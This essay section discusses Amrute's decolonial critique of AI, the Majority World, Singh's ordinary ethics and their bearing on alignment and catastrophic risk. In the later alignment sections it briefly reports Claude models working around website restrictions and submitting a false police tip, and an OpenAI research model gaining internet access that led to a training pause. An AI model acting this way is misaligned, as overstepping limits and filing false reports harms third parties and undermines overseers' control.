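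Amrute later told Hom that the language of decolonization comes from Latin America and Indigenous North America, and is "tied to movements for sovereignty" over stolen land. She cited Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's argument that decolonization is not a metaphor. By that standard, most of what the keynote recommended as "decolonial thinking," such as supporting other workers' strikes or refusing a harmful project, may improve the industry without decolonizing anything. The Māori data network comes closer, because its goal is tribal control. The five features are still a useful checklist, but the remedies they point to, such as mining royalties or better pay for online piecework, do not depend on calling the industry colonial.

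### The Majority World as a source of knowledge

Amrute warned in the keynote that criticism that focuses only on harm plays down what people in the Global South have contributed to computing. She has come to prefer the term "Majority World", which the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam coined for the regions where most people live. "Global South" and "developing world" suggest a passive periphery. She told The Good Robot that the Majority World has its own power brokers, and that critics should hold them to account too.

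In *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World* (2022), Amrute, Singh and Lara Guzmán collected more than 160 books, articles, podcasts and other works on AI outside Europe and North America and sorted them into twelve categories under three themes. "Ground realities" covers the viewpoints of particular communities, including anti-caste cultures and Indigenous protocols. "Mediating structures" covers forces such as labor, migration and war, and "framing narratives" covers broad ideas such as surveillance and extraction. In the Spanish edition, *Una guía para entender la inteligencia artificial (IA) en/desde el mundo mayoritario*, they suggest combining categories, for instance by asking what African forms of modernity reveal about how the legacy of development projects leads to extraction.

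The three treat the Majority World both as a place to study in its own right and as a method. They argue that communities produce concepts that people elsewhere can use, as well as local experience. One of their starting points is Ron Eglash's research on African design's use of fractals, patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. In the interview with Hom, Singh similarly said that AI ethics has drawn on African philosophy in moving from the individual toward relationships and communities. Amrute wanted to consider harms and alternatives together, and asked what a Zimbabwean AI project would look like if communities shaped it instead of the state.

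She had no example to offer, and a reading list can't supply one. "Majority World" covers most of humanity, so it may also hide as much as "Global South" does. The guide asks whether the term is better and what it leaves out, and acknowledges that the collection does not fully connect with projects of repair or redistribution.

### Singh's ordinary ethics

Singh (2024), in *Ordinary Ethics of Governing AI*, applies the approach to governance. He argues that AI ethics in rich countries treats AI as a tool to be designed better, while most people only have to live with it. He takes the idea of "ordinary ethics" from the anthropologist Veena Das, meaning the moral judgments people make in daily life without appealing to universal values. He asks what data people must provide to get by, which decisions officials hand over to computers, and how much "backend work" people do to make a system fit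 their lives.

Yogita, whom Singh met in India in 2015, could not register her marriage because the form required a number from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, although the law did not. The clerks agreed that she was married but said the computer would not let them record it. After months of visits and help from a lawyer, they found that they could type dots in place of the digits. In Kenya, about 40,000 citizens were in the United Nations database of Somali refugees, many because they had given their fingerprints as children in camps that offered food aid. As adults they could not get national identity cards, because nobody can be both a refugee and a citizen. Some went to court and got their cards.

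Singh's other main case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. It averaged people's income over time, which produced false debts for those with irregular work. A woman named Sally received a demand for $24,000. A class action won A$1.8 billion in refunds and canceled debts for 443,000 people. Australia is hardly part of the Majority World, but Singh says that living with such systems is a global experience that burdens people at the margins most. This view fits the idea of the Majority World as a method better than as a place.

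These systems are a form, a fingerprint database and some simple arithmetic, not AI in the usual sense. Singh replies that the distinction means little to the person at the counter. That is true, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because a lawyer can show a judge what is wrong with an average much more easily than what is wrong with a language model. Singh recommends that services require less data, let people opt out without losing access, and give them a way to seek redress. These are rules, and he sees court cases as places where ordinary ethics becomes formal. The dots got Yogita her certificate but presumably didn't help the next couple without a number, while the Australian lawsuit helped hundreds of thousands of people who had never met Sally.

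## What Amrute's positions imply for AI alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction. Amrute discusses neither in her keynote, the prize essay or her interviews, so what her positions imply for them has to be inferred.

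Her recent work deals with safety in another sense. Her book project *Staying Safer* follows activists in South Asia and its diaspora who organize online. According to a profile at The New School, she wants to know what cybersecurity would look like if neither governments nor companies defined it. In *Trustworthy Infrastructures*, Amrute (2022) introduced a Data & Society program of the same name, remarking that trust serves some communities and excludes others. Maia Woluchem took over the program in May 2024 (Data & Society, 2024), so its later research is not Amrute's. Judging by its subtitle, Amrute's 2025 article in the journal Antipode, *Thinking the Unthinkable in AI*, sets four dominant views of AI against five alternatives from the Majority World.

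### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Two of her colleagues at Data & Society did write about catastrophic risk in 2023, and both distrusted how people were discussing it. That May, researchers and executives had signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jenna Burrell, who then held Amrute's old post as director of research, saw it as a distraction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023). She drew on Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell's argument that technologists focus on a future just around the corner and so escape responsibility for the present. She pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might drive his company out of Europe. That regulation dealt with copyright, privacy and policing. She argued that a future threat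 suits AI companies better because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet.

Altman's interests are a reason to distrust him, but they are little evidence about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, weeks after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about it. Burrell claims that such talk is unfalsifiable, but her own examples count against this. She cites Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which people could check against a continuing shortage of radiologists.

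Brian Chen, the institute's policy director, worried about the word "safety." Governments were founding AI safety institutes, and Vice President Kamala Harris had said that safety covered threats to humanity as well as harm to vulnerable groups. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) warned that defining safety so broadly would narrow what people could ask for. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that by promising Black Americans safety from "lawless violence," the Truman administration made lawful state violence look legitimate, so reformers ended up modernizing the police. Chen feared that critics of AI would likewise end up auditing systems while companies went on collecting data and weakening workers.

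He was probably right about what governments prefer, but some safety campaigners had already asked for much more than audits. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. This demand was more drastic than anything in the California bills Amrute supported.

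The letter also set off a quarrel with researchers who thought it neglected harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the division people saw between two camps is largely a caricature. "AI ethics" here means work on present harms such as discrimination and mistreatment of workers, so it includes critics of mainstream AI ethics like Amrute. People on both sides support many of the same regulations, think that companies neglect their responsibilities, and worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

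Bristow and colleagues do find differences between AI safety and AI ethics. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. The safety side also tends to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Amrute shares that priority. Her arguments mostly don't depend on how likely loss of control is, so they are easier than Burrell's to combine with concern about catastrophe.

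### Who writes a model's constitution?

Bristow and colleagues define alignment loosely as the degree to which an AI system does what "we" want, and add that people disagree about what that is. Amrute would presumably first ask who "we" includes. Her subject already falls under this definition of alignment. When Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to improve his English, it changed his surname to an upper-caste one, which wasn't what he wanted. But Bristow and colleagues warn that "misalignment" can be a euphemism for discrimination, as it would be here.

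Her question about who gets to decide applies to Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its model Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

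This seems to favor Amrute's view that ethics is more than a list of rules, since practice in moral reasoning carried over better than training on specific cases. But the resemblance is shallow, because Anthropic chose the reasons, and Amrute is concerned with who chooses them and who can revise them. If the training worked perfectly, that question would matter even more, because one company's idea of good conduct would govern a vast number of conversations.

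Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is also a problem for anyone who wants communities to write constitutions for AI models. Twitter's policy against caste abuse achieved little while the reporting menu left caste out, and a constitution by Dalit activists would achieve as little if the model didn't follow it. Pursuing Amrute's question therefore also requires the technical research.

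Some developers have asked the public how AI should behave. Bristow and colleagues cite the Alignment Assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In one assembly in 2023, about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. By Amrute's standard, the company set the terms of inclusion, and the exercise left out the Majority World. Asking more people would not fix what Bristow and colleagues call "preference adaptation," in which disadvantaged people learn to expect less than would be good for them. A model that gave them exactly what they asked for would serve them badly even though it would appear well aligned.

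Other scholars have brought decolonial thought to alignment more directly. *Decolonial AI* (2020) includes value alignment among the technical fields where critics should ask who develops AI and where. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) draws on excluded knowledge, including *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu idea of duties particular to a person's situation, which in the classical law books includes caste. Amrute has said that the Majority World has its own power brokers, and she would presumably want to know who interprets the idea before anyone trains a model on it.

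### Effects that nobody foresaw

Amrute holds that nobody can fully predict the effects of digital technologies. Much safety research shares this premise and leads to the same advice, which is to keep watching a system after release and stay able to change it. The principle also counts against people in AI ethics who are confident that loss of control won't happen, since they are making a prediction too.

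Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

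Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and the damage does seem small. But the incident happened while the company was testing or using its own models, so the department Amrute proposed, which would study products' effects on communities, might have missed it. Her earlier remark, from 2022, that capital "subjects populations to experiment with its new technologies" fits better. She went on to talk about governments that buy systems that don't work, though, and the Philadelphia police hadn't bought anything.

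Continual re-evaluation can only correct mistakes that people survive. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* defends gradual improvement by comparing AI with aviation, where decades of learning from failures turned early inspections into strict standards. Investigators can study a plane crash and use what they learn to fix other planes, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no investigators and no other systems to fix. Developers therefore need good evidence of safety before they run a dangerous system.

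OpenAI has partly moved toward this. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had already reported an earlier two-week pause of some training (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now prepares evidence-based arguments for safety and reviews a model before staff use it and again before release. Companies don't usually halt their most important work over a purely speculative problem, so loss of control is a present concern, even though these incidents were far from catastrophic.

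### The people who rate the answers

Alignment also depends on workers who rarely appear in discussions of it. In one common method, workers compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train software to predict these choices, then train the model to give answers that the software scores highly. Other workers label violent or abusive text to train filters that recognize it. Amrute argued in her 2019 article that digital laborers should count among the designers of the platforms they work on. If so, raters should help write the instructions they work from, because those instructions determine which answers count as better.

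In 2022, Williams, Miceli and Gebru wrote in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that some workers behind AI systems earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Many data labelers got instructions in English, which they did not speak, and could lose the work if they misunderstood. In Kenya, the contractor Sama monitored the workers who moderated content for Meta to make sure they judged each video within 50 seconds, regardless of its length. Richard Kirk, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lists Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela and Brazil as major hubs for such labor, and says that weak labor protections, favorable exchange rates and a young, connected workforce attract the firms. AI companies have since also hired doctors and programmers as raters, at much higher pay, so the 2022 figure describes only the bottom of the market.

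Even a safety researcher who has no interest in wages should care about the 50 seconds. Time magazine suggested that the rush might explain why videos inciting violence stayed on Facebook in Ethiopia. Labelers under similar pressure would presumably make more mistakes, and a model trained on their labels would learn those mistakes. Developers can also replace the raters, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it introduced a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, so people no longer have to rate how harmful each answer is. This spares workers from reading some horrible material, but it also takes away what little influence they had on the design.

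Williams and colleagues called superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality" and a distraction from labor. The AI agents of 2026 make that dismissal look hasty, but the evidence on working conditions doesn't depend on it. Their remedy resembles the alliance Amrute hopes for between engineers and everyone else in the firm, and they have a case to support it. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon, cofounded a climate group whose open letter was signed by more than 8,700 employees. Amazon disciplined them after a walkout but fired them only later, hours after the group had invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe conditions at the start of the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled. The timing suggests that the company feared the alliance more than the open letter, though this is only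 one case.

### Who can refuse a catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe would hit the Majority World too, and perhaps harder, so people who work on catastrophic risk can fairly object when critics call it a worry of the rich. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, countries with few hospitals and no vaccine factories would probably wait longest for help, as many did during Covid-19. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off, as Amrute does, therefore has a reason to want to prevent such a catastrophe.

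Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem with superintelligence is the raw power it would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system could be a disaster in the wrong hands, which makes Amrute's question about who decides central to catastrophic risk.

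Amrute could accept all of this and still reply that who bears a risk, and who may refuse it, depends on power. A few companies choose to create a danger that everyone may share. OpenAI made both the decision to stop in September 2026 and the decision to start again eleven days later. It can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but nobody in Nairobi can give that order. Poorer countries are in a weak position to refuse even much smaller things. The AI Now Institute has published criticism of a health partnership that would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades.

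This reply is persuasive, but it requires more than refusal in Amrute's sense, which is declining to take part. A country can avoid a résumé screener by declining to use it, but declining to use another country's model wouldn't protect it from a pandemic that someone abroad starts with that model. To refuse that risk, its people would need the power to stop a foreign company from training or releasing a system, which in practice means regulators, courts or a treaty. States hold most of that power, and in *Staying Safer* Amrute is looking for security beyond what states offer. But she has also said that we can't do without policy frameworks, so she could probably accept a treaty if countries without AI companies had a real vote in it.
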